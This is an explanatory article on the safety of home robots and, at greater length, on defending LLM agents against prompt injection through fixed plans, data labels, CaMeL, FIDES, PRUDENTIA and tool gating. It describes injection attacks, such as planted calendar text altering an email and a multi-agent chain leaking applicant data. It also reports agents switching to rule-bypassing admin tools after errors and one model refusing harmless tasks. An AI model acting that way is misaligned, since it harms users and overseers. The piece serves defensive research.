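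Henry Evans, who is paralysed and cannot speak, has tested robots at home with his caregivers for about 15 years. He says in IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026) that they first ask where the emergency stop is and how to activate it, and that they use it "surprisingly often". When someone presses the stop, a wheeled robot freezes, but a two-legged robot collapses on whatever is underneath it, which may be the patient.

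The danger of a fall can be roughly estimated by modelling NEO as a uniform rigid rod 1.68 m long, tipping over from its feet. Its centre of mass falls 0.84 m, which releases 30 × 9.81 × 0.84, or about 250 J, more than eight times the energy it has when walking. The top of the rod hits the floor at about 7 m/s, calculated as √(3·g·L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the height. This speed doesn't depend on mass, so a lighter robot of the same height lands with less energy but just as fast. A real robot would crumple and fall somewhat differently. Someone lying in bed or using a wheelchair can't easily move out of its way.

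Designers could add brakes that lock the joints, but a robot locked in mid-step topples. They could also have the robot sit or kneel before it switches off. Humanoid Guide reports that 1X's software teaches NEO to sit, kneel, lie down and get up again. Sitting or kneeling first would help when someone wants to stop a working robot, but if the battery, sensors or controller have failed, the robot may be unable to sit down.

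### One arm and no legs

Stretch's shape avoids most of this problem. Its telescoping arm extends horizontally and slides up and down a mast. A conventional arm needs a strong shoulder motor because holding a 2 kg load 0.8 m from the shoulder takes about 16 newton-metres of torque for the load alone. On Stretch, the mast resists that torque, and the lift motor needs to supply only about 20 N to hold up the same load. Hello Robot can therefore use weaker, lighter motors and keep most of the weight in the base.

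The earlier model weighed about 24 kg. If its centre of mass was 30 cm above the floor, which is a guess, falling over would release at most about 70 J of energy. Hello Robot makes the same argument for the current Stretch 4, contrasting its "low-potential-energy design" with full-size humanoids.

The safety guide describes the dangers that remain. The earlier Stretch could drive down a flight of stairs, because its drop sensors didn't stop the wheels. It could also pull itself over with its arm, catch hair in its rollers, and cut someone with the edges of its wrist. In theory the lift could press with nearly 200 N, more than the factory limit for a trapped hand, although software normally stops it sooner. Hello Robot limits motor torque in the firmware and slows the base when the arm is high and extended, but a determined user can exceed the robot's conservative settings by changing its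 hardware or software. The company also offers no safety guarantee for the stop button on that model.

Hello Robot's Stretch 4 is heavier and taller than the previous version and moves twice as fast, so at full speed it has more than four times the kinetic energy. Wessling (2026), in *Hello Robot’s latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger*, explains that the robot had to be taller to work around the heads of people in powered wheelchairs. Its removable battery weighs 13.6 kg, more than half the weight of the previous version. Hello Robot added laser scanners and cameras to detect a child or pet behind the robot, but sensing protects people only if the software reacts correctly. The company's chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, says it is still building its safety layer and wouldn't call the robot safety-certified.

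Stretch can't climb stairs because it has no legs, and its single arm makes it a poor choice for folding sheets or opening jars. Humanoids are not yet dependable on stairs either, so the lack of legs is a smaller disadvantage than it seems. When Quanta Magazine's reporter asked whether two leading humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway, Jonathan Hurst of Agility answered "Not reliably", and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was completely solved.

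For some users, the simpler body is an advantage. Evans can control perhaps one or two joints at a time. Stretch 4 has eight independent movements plus its gripper, while Humanoid Guide lists 75 for NEO. Evans also points out that people who can't walk have already adapted their homes for wheels. According to Hello Robot, people with severe mobility impairments have used Stretch robots to fetch drinks, close blinds and feed themselves.

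O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, describes a Stretch 4 that a university laboratory operates in the New Hampshire home of Brian Marquis, who has dementia after a brain injury. The robot reminds him to eat, drink, wash and take his medicine, and shows him exercise videos. His wife says it saves her hours of work a day and lets her leave the house for groceries. Almost none of the robot's tasks needs even one arm, though this is only one family in a research project.

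### People who fill the gap from a distance

NEO has the hands and legs for a much wider range of chores, but its software can't yet make full use of them. 1X says NEO works autonomously by default, and that owners can schedule a company employee, called an Expert, to guide it through chores it doesn't know. In 2025, Børnich predicted that NEO would do most household tasks by itself when it shipped the following year. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (October 2026) reported that NEO was on sale but was still controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. The robot's newest hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, also finds that it lacks reliable autonomy.

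An operator can recognise a hot pan or a sleeping baby, but a consumer headset gives the operator no sense of touch. Road to VR's reviewer compares the work to pouring wine with numb hands, and suspects that the connection adds a delay. If the delay were a fifth of a second, a walking NEO would travel 28 cm before the operator saw that something had gone wrong.

The operator also sees inside the home. 1X lets owners set areas the robot may not enter and blur people's faces, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that NEO's ears light up blue when someone takes control. These measures limit the interface, but the remote connection widens it considerably. An intruder who broke into the connection would control a moving body as well as a camera. NEO's low weight would still give the household some protection, which is a good argument for building safety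 into the body even when the company trusts its operators.

Stretch also relies on people, but the person controlling it is often the one who needs its help. It can map, navigate and charge on its own, but its built-in autonomous grasping is only at the level of a demonstration. That is a serious limitation for someone who wants the laundry done while they are out. For Evans, who calls Stretch 4 his only means of interacting with his physical surroundings, being in control is a large part of the robot's value.

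### Makers that chose to wait

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said that household humanoids would have to wait until after industrial ones and probably wouldn't arrive within two or three years. heise online's *Unitree won't release humanoid household robots for now* reports that he cited the additional safety requirements, but adds that the robots' shortcomings at housework were probably another reason. To the extent that Unitree had no useful household robot to sell, it gave up little by staying out of homes, and doing so was hardly a deliberate limit.

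Unitree's robots have since become more capable. In July 2026, the company showed a humanoid sorting laundry by colour, according to iProfesional's *China presenta su robot humanoide más avanzado* (2026). This was a demonstration, not a household product, but a month earlier Unitree had cut the price of its R1 humanoid from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan, with immediate delivery, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). A maker's decision not to market a robot for homes does little to keep it out of them once anyone can order one.

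Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* sets more definite conditions for a home humanoid. The robot must be capable enough, cost no more than a family car, and have a calculated risk of injury that outside parties have validated. The company considers 95% reliability unacceptable because a robot doing 20 chores a day would fail at one a day on average. Agility says its robots still fall, which it accepts inside a work cell with barriers but not in a home. It also wants makers to control the risk of pinching someone who moves a switched-off robot, which a speed limit would not address.

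Agility sells robots to warehouses and factories, so waiting to enter the home suits its business. Requiring outside validation first is still sensible, and it would settle the question that 1X's head injury score leaves open.

### Standards for robots that balance

Validation requires a standard to test against, and the one that deals most directly with falling, ISO 25785-1, doesn't cover homes. It is a committee draft, which Agility helped write, of safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance. A related ISO draft defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. A family can't keep people away from a robot that might fall at home the way a factory can.

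ISO 13482 applies to home robots. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the final draft of a second edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use and takes account of the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. The draft was still going through final approval in May 2026, when Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticised it in *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026).

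Lee's complaint is about hazards caused by how people and robots react to each other. For instance, someone might step back from an approaching robot and trip over a rug without the robot touching them. The revision acknowledges hazards like unpredictable movement and wrong autonomous decisions, but Lee says it sets no binding limits, test methods or means of enforcement for them. He also objects that the groups that write the standard don't systematically include older people, who are often the intended users. If a committee bases its tests on how a healthy adult walks, a robot could pass them and still move too suddenly for someone with a walking frame.

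These hazards are harder to measure than a blow to the head, so a standard could reasonably settle the easier tests first. Lee also doubts that makers can solve the problem by restricting where and around whom a robot works, because a humanoid that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults would not be much use in a home. That objection is strong for a robot sold for every household but weaker for Stretch, because a home adapted for a wheelchair already has the level floors and wide doorways that a wheeled robot needs.

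## Agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text

Developers have to limit a software agent's actions because it has no weight or speed to reduce. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable safety guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model. Better training and attack detection would help, but they could not guarantee that every attack would fail. The researchers therefore propose agents that are deliberately unable to carry out arbitrary tasks.

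Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its surroundings. Applied crudely, this would rule out most of what an email assistant does, because the assistant reads a stranger's message before doing almost anything. Several of their designs avoid this by having the agent decide what to do before it reads any untrusted text.

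### Six ways to restrict an agent

The strictest of their six patterns is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot might only be able to fetch a link to someone's last order or point them to the password settings. The looser plan-then-execute pattern lets the model see the results of its tool calls, but only after it has committed to a list of calls.

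In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without dangerous tools reads each untrusted document and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no. If an agent is gathering invoices to send to the accounts department, a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent email other files to a stranger.

The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, extends this idea. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The code-then-execute pattern goes further by having the privileged model write its whole plan as a program.

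Context minimisation guards against hostile users. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer an enormous discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message so that the model doesn't see the instructions when it writes its reply.

### What planted text can still change

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Under plan-then-execute, the assistant writes a plan with two steps before it opens the calendar:

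1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to John Doe's address, leaving the body blank for now.

An attacker might be able to plant instructions in the calendar by sending the user an invitation. The instructions can't add a third step or change the email's address, because the plan already fixes both. But the model has to read the calendar to write the email, so the instructions can still change anything in the body. The email might leave out a meeting, or include something private from earlier in the conversation.

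In the two-model design, the privileged model stores the calendar in a variable without reading it. It has the quarantined model format the contents, then passes the result to the email tool by variable name. Ordinary software inserts the actual text when the tool runs. If the quarantined model receives only the calendar, it can't leak anything else, but it can still produce a false schedule. If John has an assistant that reads his mail, the planted text may reach that assistant too.

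Security researchers distinguish control flow (which tools run, in what order and under what conditions) from data flow (what passes between them). Both patterns protect the control flow. This prevents most of the danger when an agent sends a schedule to a known person, but much less when the user asks it to pay an invoice, because the amount and account number are data taken from the invoice.

### Labels that follow the data

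Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, can protect some of the data flow as well. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything made from it inherits the label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply this method to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, using two kinds of label.

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If an agent summarises one document that Ana, Ben and Carol may read and another that Ben, Carol and Dev may read, the summary gets the overlap:

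{Ana, Ben, Carol} ∩ {Ben, Carol, Dev} = {Ben, Carol}

It is hard to tell which parts of the input affected a language model's output, so the system normally treats the output as depending on all of it. Once the model has read a single email from a stranger, all its later output is therefore untrusted, including its choice of which tools to call.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. One rule allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send information only to people who already have permission to read it. A developer can apply either or both rules to a given tool.

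In the schedule example, an agent with a single model fails the first rule even when nobody is attacking it, because it has read the calendar by the time it tries to send the email. With the calendar in a variable, the privileged model decides to send the email based only on the user's request, so the email goes out. The email's body is still untrusted, which a developer could accept for a schedule. For a bank transfer, the developer could require a trusted amount and account number. The agent would then refuse to pay using details from an emailed invoice, even a genuine one.

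These checks track information the agent copies from place to place, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. The protection also depends on people writing the right labels and policies.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, a 2025 system that some of the researchers behind the six patterns helped to design, combines labels with a plan written as a program. Its privileged model writes Python code from the user's request and a description of the available tools (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A special interpreter runs the code, tracks where each value came from and checks the policies at every tool call. If the program contains branches, untrusted data may determine which one runs, but it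 can't add a new one.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if showing it would make the planner's context less trusted. Suppose a user asks FIDES to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The planner can have a quarantined model answer yes or no to whether the emails contain a request, then use that answer to choose the next step.

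That answer gives the planner one bit of untrusted information. An attacker could use it to get a bogus event into the calendar, but one bit can't carry an instruction to forward the inbox. A choice among eight options would carry three bits, and a developer can decide how many bits are acceptable for each action. The FIDES planner can also open the variable and read the full text, but after that it can't take any action that requires a trusted context.

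### What the restrictions cost

The usual test of these systems is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, in a simulated office workspace, Slack messaging service, travel agency and bank. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code inspects the inbox or bank account afterwards to check whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. Other tests use a language model as the judge, which planted text could also mislead.

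Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version finished when nobody was attacking, and the last row weights each setting by its number of tasks:

| Setting | Tasks | No restrictions | Labels and policies only | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
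| Banking | 16 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| All | 97 | 81.9 | 40.8 | 51.7 |

FIDES finished 30 percentage points fewer tasks than the unrestricted agent. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) likewise put the loss from deterministic defences on this test at up to 30%. Hiding data in variables allows some of what the policies alone would block, but about half the tasks still go unfinished.

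Much of the loss in banking and Slack is intentional. The FIDES team classifies 20 of the 97 tasks as ones where the right actions or answer depend on what the agent reads, and 16 of those are in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent.

The loss in travel has a different cause. The policies block very little there, because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context, but GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. When the researchers switched to o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks. That part of the loss came from the model's weakness rather than from the limit, so it should shrink as models improve.

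Without restrictions, 152 attacks succeeded, and with policy checks none did, after the researchers excluded cases that the test misjudged. However, they had marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company setting up a real agent has no list of the attacks it will face, so it would have to decide for itself whether to trust, say, the name on a shared file, and an attacker could exploit a wrong decision.

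### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons make restricted agents look worse than they are. They argue that, in practice, developers who worry about attacks don't let an unrestricted agent act freely. Agents like GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve consequential actions. Yet earlier studies gave restricted agents no approvals and compared them with unrestricted agents whose every action went ahead, as if a person had approved it.

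They propose measuring the task completion rate with at most k approvals, or TCR@k. If an agent attempts n tasks, then

TCR@k = (tasks finished with k approvals or fewer) / n

An invented example with five tasks shows how much the comparison matters. One agent asks before every consequential action, while the other asks only when the labels fail to clear it:

| Task | Approvals, agent that always asks | Approvals, agent with labels |
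|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | 0 | 0 |
| Send the schedule to the boss | 1 | 0 |
| Book a room and invite two people | 2 | 0 |
| Pay an emailed invoice | 1 | 1 |
| Work through an emailed to-do list | 4 | Fails |

The agent that always asks has a TCR@0 of 20% and a TCR@1 of 60%, and it reaches 100% with four or more approvals. The agent with labels scores 60% with no approvals and 80% with one or more. The agent with labels therefore scores 40 points higher when neither agent gets approvals, and 20 points lower when both get unlimited approvals. Comparing its 60% with the other agent's 100% would make labels appear to lower the score by 40 points, but those two scores allow different numbers of approvals.

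The objection is fair for anyone who would otherwise approve each action. But some users let an agent run without asking for approval, and the original comparison is right for them. They would finish fewer tasks with the restricted agent but face a lower risk of attack.

### An agent that plans around its own restrictions

FIDES doesn't give its planner the policies, so the planner may open an untrusted email it didn't need to read and then be unable to act. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to avoid this. Its planner receives the policy for each tool and the label on its own context, and the system prompts it to justify opening a variable and to list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

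PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving actions one by one. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can do all ten without further approval. This saves nine interruptions but makes a mistake more serious. If the user endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction, the agent treats that instruction as trusted for the rest of the task, whereas wrongly approving a single action permits only that action.

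The team tested four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The last column counts approvals over all the tasks that each agent finished, and the figure for PRUDENTIA follows from the reported 2.9-fold reduction:

| Agent | Tasks finished with no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Same agent with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
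| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

PRUDENTIA's rate of finishing tasks without help was 9 percentage points higher than FIDES's, but on this model it needed only slightly fewer approvals. The largest reduction was with o4-mini, where approvals fell 1.9-fold, from 36.8 to 19.2. Very little of that drop is due to PRUDENTIA finishing slightly fewer tasks there (73.2% against 75.7%), which lowers the count because it excludes unfinished tasks. Approvals per finished task still fell from about 0.50 to 0.27.

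If each approval took a person 30 seconds, the 48 requests from the agent that always asks would take 24 minutes, and PRUDENTIA's 17 would take about 8. That saves only about 10 seconds per task over the 97 tasks. For most people, the bigger gain is probably that an agent can finish more jobs while they do something else. The count also assumes that a person approves every request in a run without attacks, so it measures how often the agent interrupts someone, not how well that person would spot an attack.

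PRUDENTIA did even better on WASP, a test in which an agent comments on or upvotes posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain planted instructions. The instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also needed no approvals and finished at least as many tasks in every comparison. These tasks don't depend on what a post says, so hiding the text didn't make them harder. On Reddit with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA finished 58% of tasks and the ordinary agent finished 25%, because PRUDENTIA never saw the text that distracted the ordinary agent.

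### Tasks that change along the way

Most of AgentDojo's tasks suit a fixed plan, so the test may understate how much such a plan limits an agent. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of the 97 tasks in *AgentDojo* that require the agent to change its plan partway through (*AgentDyn*). That is fewer than the 20 that depend on data, perhaps because a plan can handle some of those with a branch. AgentDojo's tasks take 3.5 steps on average, and the environment rarely contains a helpful instruction, so a defence loses little by ignoring every instruction that doesn't come from the user.

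Real websites contain many helpful instructions. A checkout page may tell customers to log in first, and an agent that ignores this can't buy anything. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that each contain at least one such instruction, take about seven steps and require replanning. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan finished far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. Filters designed to remove malicious instructions also performed poorly. They often failed to distinguish these from helpful ones, and some reduced the completion rate almost to zero.

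The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that 34 of 41 defences can't handle tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, because these defences let the agent follow only the user's prompt. Setting up a program by following its configuration file is an ordinary example of such a task.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that a fixed plan can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing software package. They want agents to be able to revise both the plan and the policies. To stop an attacker from controlling the revision, a model would assess each proposed change from a short, structured description, without seeing the raw text behind it. This would allow some tasks that a fixed plan can't complete, but relying on a model's assessment would make the safeguard partly probabilistic again.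 They would also have people decide ambiguous cases, such as whether to install a package that a web page recommends.

Fixed plans best suit repetitive office work, where the steps rarely change. They work poorly for debugging, because nobody knows which files matter until they have read some of them.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer the way a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It does this even though a fixed plan seems unworkable for such agents, since a person normally looks at the screen before every click.

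Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a screen than for agents that use ordinary tools, because a click has no fixed meaning. A tool for sending email has a recipient and a body that a policy can check, but a click at a given point might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is there. The plan also has to cover many possible screens, since a browser may or may not already be open and a cookie notice may cover the page.

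The researchers have the planner write all the likely alternatives into the plan in advance. At each stage, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, a quarantined language model checks the description against a condition in the plan, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The planner never sees the screen, the description or the result of the check. On average, a plan contains 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for a plan in AgentDojo. About half of the plan goes unused in any one run. Foerster and colleagues suggest that people could inspect a plan before it runs, but few users would, because the average plan is 213 lines of code.

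The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and report that it kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The 57% comes from 109 tasks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, of which the restricted version finished 62. These appear to be the automatically scored tasks that Claude had finished without restrictions, since the number of tasks matches.

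That measure is generous because it counted a task as finished if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the restricted system finished 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28%. A user who runs a task once and can't tell a good attempt from a bad one should expect a rate closer to 28%. The unrestricted Claude was also limited to 15 steps. It finished 37.7% of the full test, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps, so the loss relative to Claude at its best could be larger.

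Fixing the plan first may reduce performance less as planners improve. Three very different models for operating the screen scored within 3.3 points of each other over five attempts, which suggests that the planner mattered more. The way it plans also made a large difference. One version completed 35 of 60 tasks in three attempts with instructions to observe, check and then act, and 11 without them.

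The restricted system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unrestricted agent. A version based on FIDES performed about as well but used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planner again at every step with the whole history. False readings of the screen can still affect which of the plan's approved steps the agent takes.

### When one agent instructs another

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, with one assigning tasks to the others. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this is true of CaMeL.

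In one experiment, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three agents were running CaMeL correctly. The coordinator's planner never read the applicants' details, so text planted in the database couldn't change its plan. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also sent the details to an outside address.

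The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses to pass on an instruction that depends on the output of any tool. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that splits each setting's tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The table gives the effect on ordinary tasks:

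| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | Tasks finished without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The task figures for Fable 5 exclude 52 harmless tasks that it refused to attempt, possibly because it recognised the setting as a test of attacks. Most failures under CaMeL happened because the agent committed to a plan before a tool's result showed that another step was needed.

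Among the models that could do most of the tasks to begin with, the two newest lost the least. The pattern is less clear on AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance work, where multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score from 87.5% to 79.5% but Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%.

The newest models also have the least to gain on this test. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any restriction, so multi-CaMeL lowered its score by 21 points with no measurable security benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that the model is safe, because the test uses a fixed set of attacks. In a large public competition where attackers could adapt, some attacks succeeded against every frontier model.

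Suppose a person needs five minutes, worth £5, to do each task the agent fails, and a successful attack costs £5,000. Losing 21 tasks in every 100 then costs about £1 per task attempted, so for GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL would be worth having if it prevented at least one successful attack in every 5,000 tasks or so. Without it, an agent that only reads its own company's files may well suffer fewer successful attacks than that, but one that reads mail from strangers all day could easily suffer more. A test with fixed attacks can't settle whether an agent's rate is high enough to justify multi-CaMeL.

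## Agents shown only the tools a task needs

A fixed plan works badly when nobody knows the steps in advance. Developers can instead let an agent plan as it goes, but show it only the tools it needs at each step. For example, an agent can summarise an email without seeing the tools that send, forward or delete mail, so an instruction planted in the email can't make it use them.

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) contrast hiding tools with using guardrails, which allow or block a call after the agent attempts it. A guardrail has to detect each bad call, including those an attacker has made to look legitimate. Hiding a tool avoids that problem but brings back the difficulty of deciding beforehand what the task needs.

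### How often agents choose the stronger tool

Hiding tools would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that would do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, which has 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as healthcare, education and databases. Each scenario has six tools, any of which can finish the task. Three are ordinary, and three have wider powers than the task needs or bypass a safety check. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works. The other three tools work every time.

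The benchmark counts a violation if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. In one scenario, a user wanted to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error with advice to retry, but the agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

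Most violations followed an error like this. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one in 13 scenarios after a single ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios with and without the errors. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when everything worked, but committed a violation in 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first. They tested only three small models this way, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such effect.

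### What training and labels achieve

Training agents to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem of agents using tools with more privileges than a task needs, probably because the requests themselves, such as enrolling a student, are harmless. When Yang and colleagues applied one such training method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its violation rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

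The researchers then trained models to prefer weaker tools. Training began with about 2,000 example runs and continued in simulated scenarios. A run received a reward of 1 if it finished using only ordinary tools and −1 if it used a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the model kept at least 99% of its scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

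Some of that improvement may come from agents delaying their use of powerful tools rather than avoiding them. A run also earned 0.3 if the agent tried every ordinary tool once before turning to a powerful one, and the benchmark doesn't count that as a violation. The powerful tool was still unnecessary, because any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second call.

Parkinson and colleagues found this kind of delay when they labeled each tool with its privilege level. The labels halved Qwen3.5-397B's violation rate, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the share of scenarios it finished without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. An added instruction to use the least privilege and retry failed tools raised that share to 51.1%, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

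Removing the powerful tools would reduce that figure to zero. The effect on how many tasks an agent finishes would depend on what it does after an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would lose little, because it used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure, so it finished only 19.9% of scenarios. An agent that relies on powerful tools to get past errors would have to learn to retry the ordinary ones.

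### Choosing a route by cost and risk

Iyer and Babu's system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), uses ordinary software to decide which tools an agent sees. The software keeps a list of established facts, such as that the agent has found a file. Each tool's description gives the facts the tool requires (its preconditions) and the facts it adds (its effects), along with its cost, its risk level and any authorisation required before the agent may see it.

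At every step, the software searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the user's goal, and shows the agent only what comes next. It prefers the sequence with the lowest score:

score = total cost + λ × total risk

Each call counts as 1 unit of work. Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action 4. The operator sets λ according to how much extra work is worth doing to avoid risk.

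In a hypothetical example, a user wants an outdated file removed from a shared folder. Deleting it takes one call and scores 1 + 4λ. Finding the file, opening it to check and moving it to an archive takes three calls, but only the move carries any risk, so this route scores 3 + λ.

| λ | Delete | Find, check and archive | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Delete |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | Delete |
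| 1 | 5 | 4 | Archive |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | Archive |

The routes tie when 1 + 4λ = 3 + λ, or λ = 2/3. Iyer and Babu use λ = 2 by default, so an irreversible action counts as much as eight extra calls.

The score only chooses the route. A separate gate hides any risky tool that lacks the required authorisation, even if it is next on the best route. For example, an agent replying to an email can't see the send tool until the software has recorded a confirmed recipient. If an authorisation is missing, RACG shows the agent a tool that can obtain it, such as a confirmation step. If no tool can, RACG keeps the risky tool hidden and asks the user for help.

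### What RACG blocked and what it withheld

Iyer and Babu first tested RACG with a scripted agent that obeys every planted instruction if it can see the necessary tool. The last column covers only tasks that eventually need an authorised risky tool:

| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeed | Needed tool visible when needed | Tasks failed because a needed tool was withheld |
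|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| All that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Next on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% | 88% | 0% |
| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 88% | 50% |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 94% | 0% |

Showing only the next tool on the shortest route removed most of the danger even without the gate. More surprisingly, a low risk penalty (λ = 0.5) made the agent less useful. The software kept choosing a dangerous shortcut, the gate kept hiding it, and the agent got stuck. A higher penalty sent the agent along the longer route, where it could obtain the authorisation.

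The team then ran 240 attacks on each of seven hosted models: three versions of Claude, GPT-OSS 120B and three Amazon Nova models. When the software showed the next tool on the shortest route, every model made the attacker's call 25% of the time. With RACG at λ = 2, no model made that call. All seven finished every task that needed an authorised tool, and token use rose by about 17% on average. Iyer and Babu report the two measures of wrongly withheld tools only for the scripted agent, so the completion rate is the main evidence that the gate wasn't too strict for the hosted models.

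The identical 25% rate across seven such different models probably reflects the test's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. Where the hosting service allowed it, the test also forced the model to select a tool, so the model had little chance to refuse if only the dangerous tool was shown. The experiment confirms that the filter works as its designers intended, but it isn't a good measure of how often attacks on these models would succeed.

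### Who supplies the authorisation

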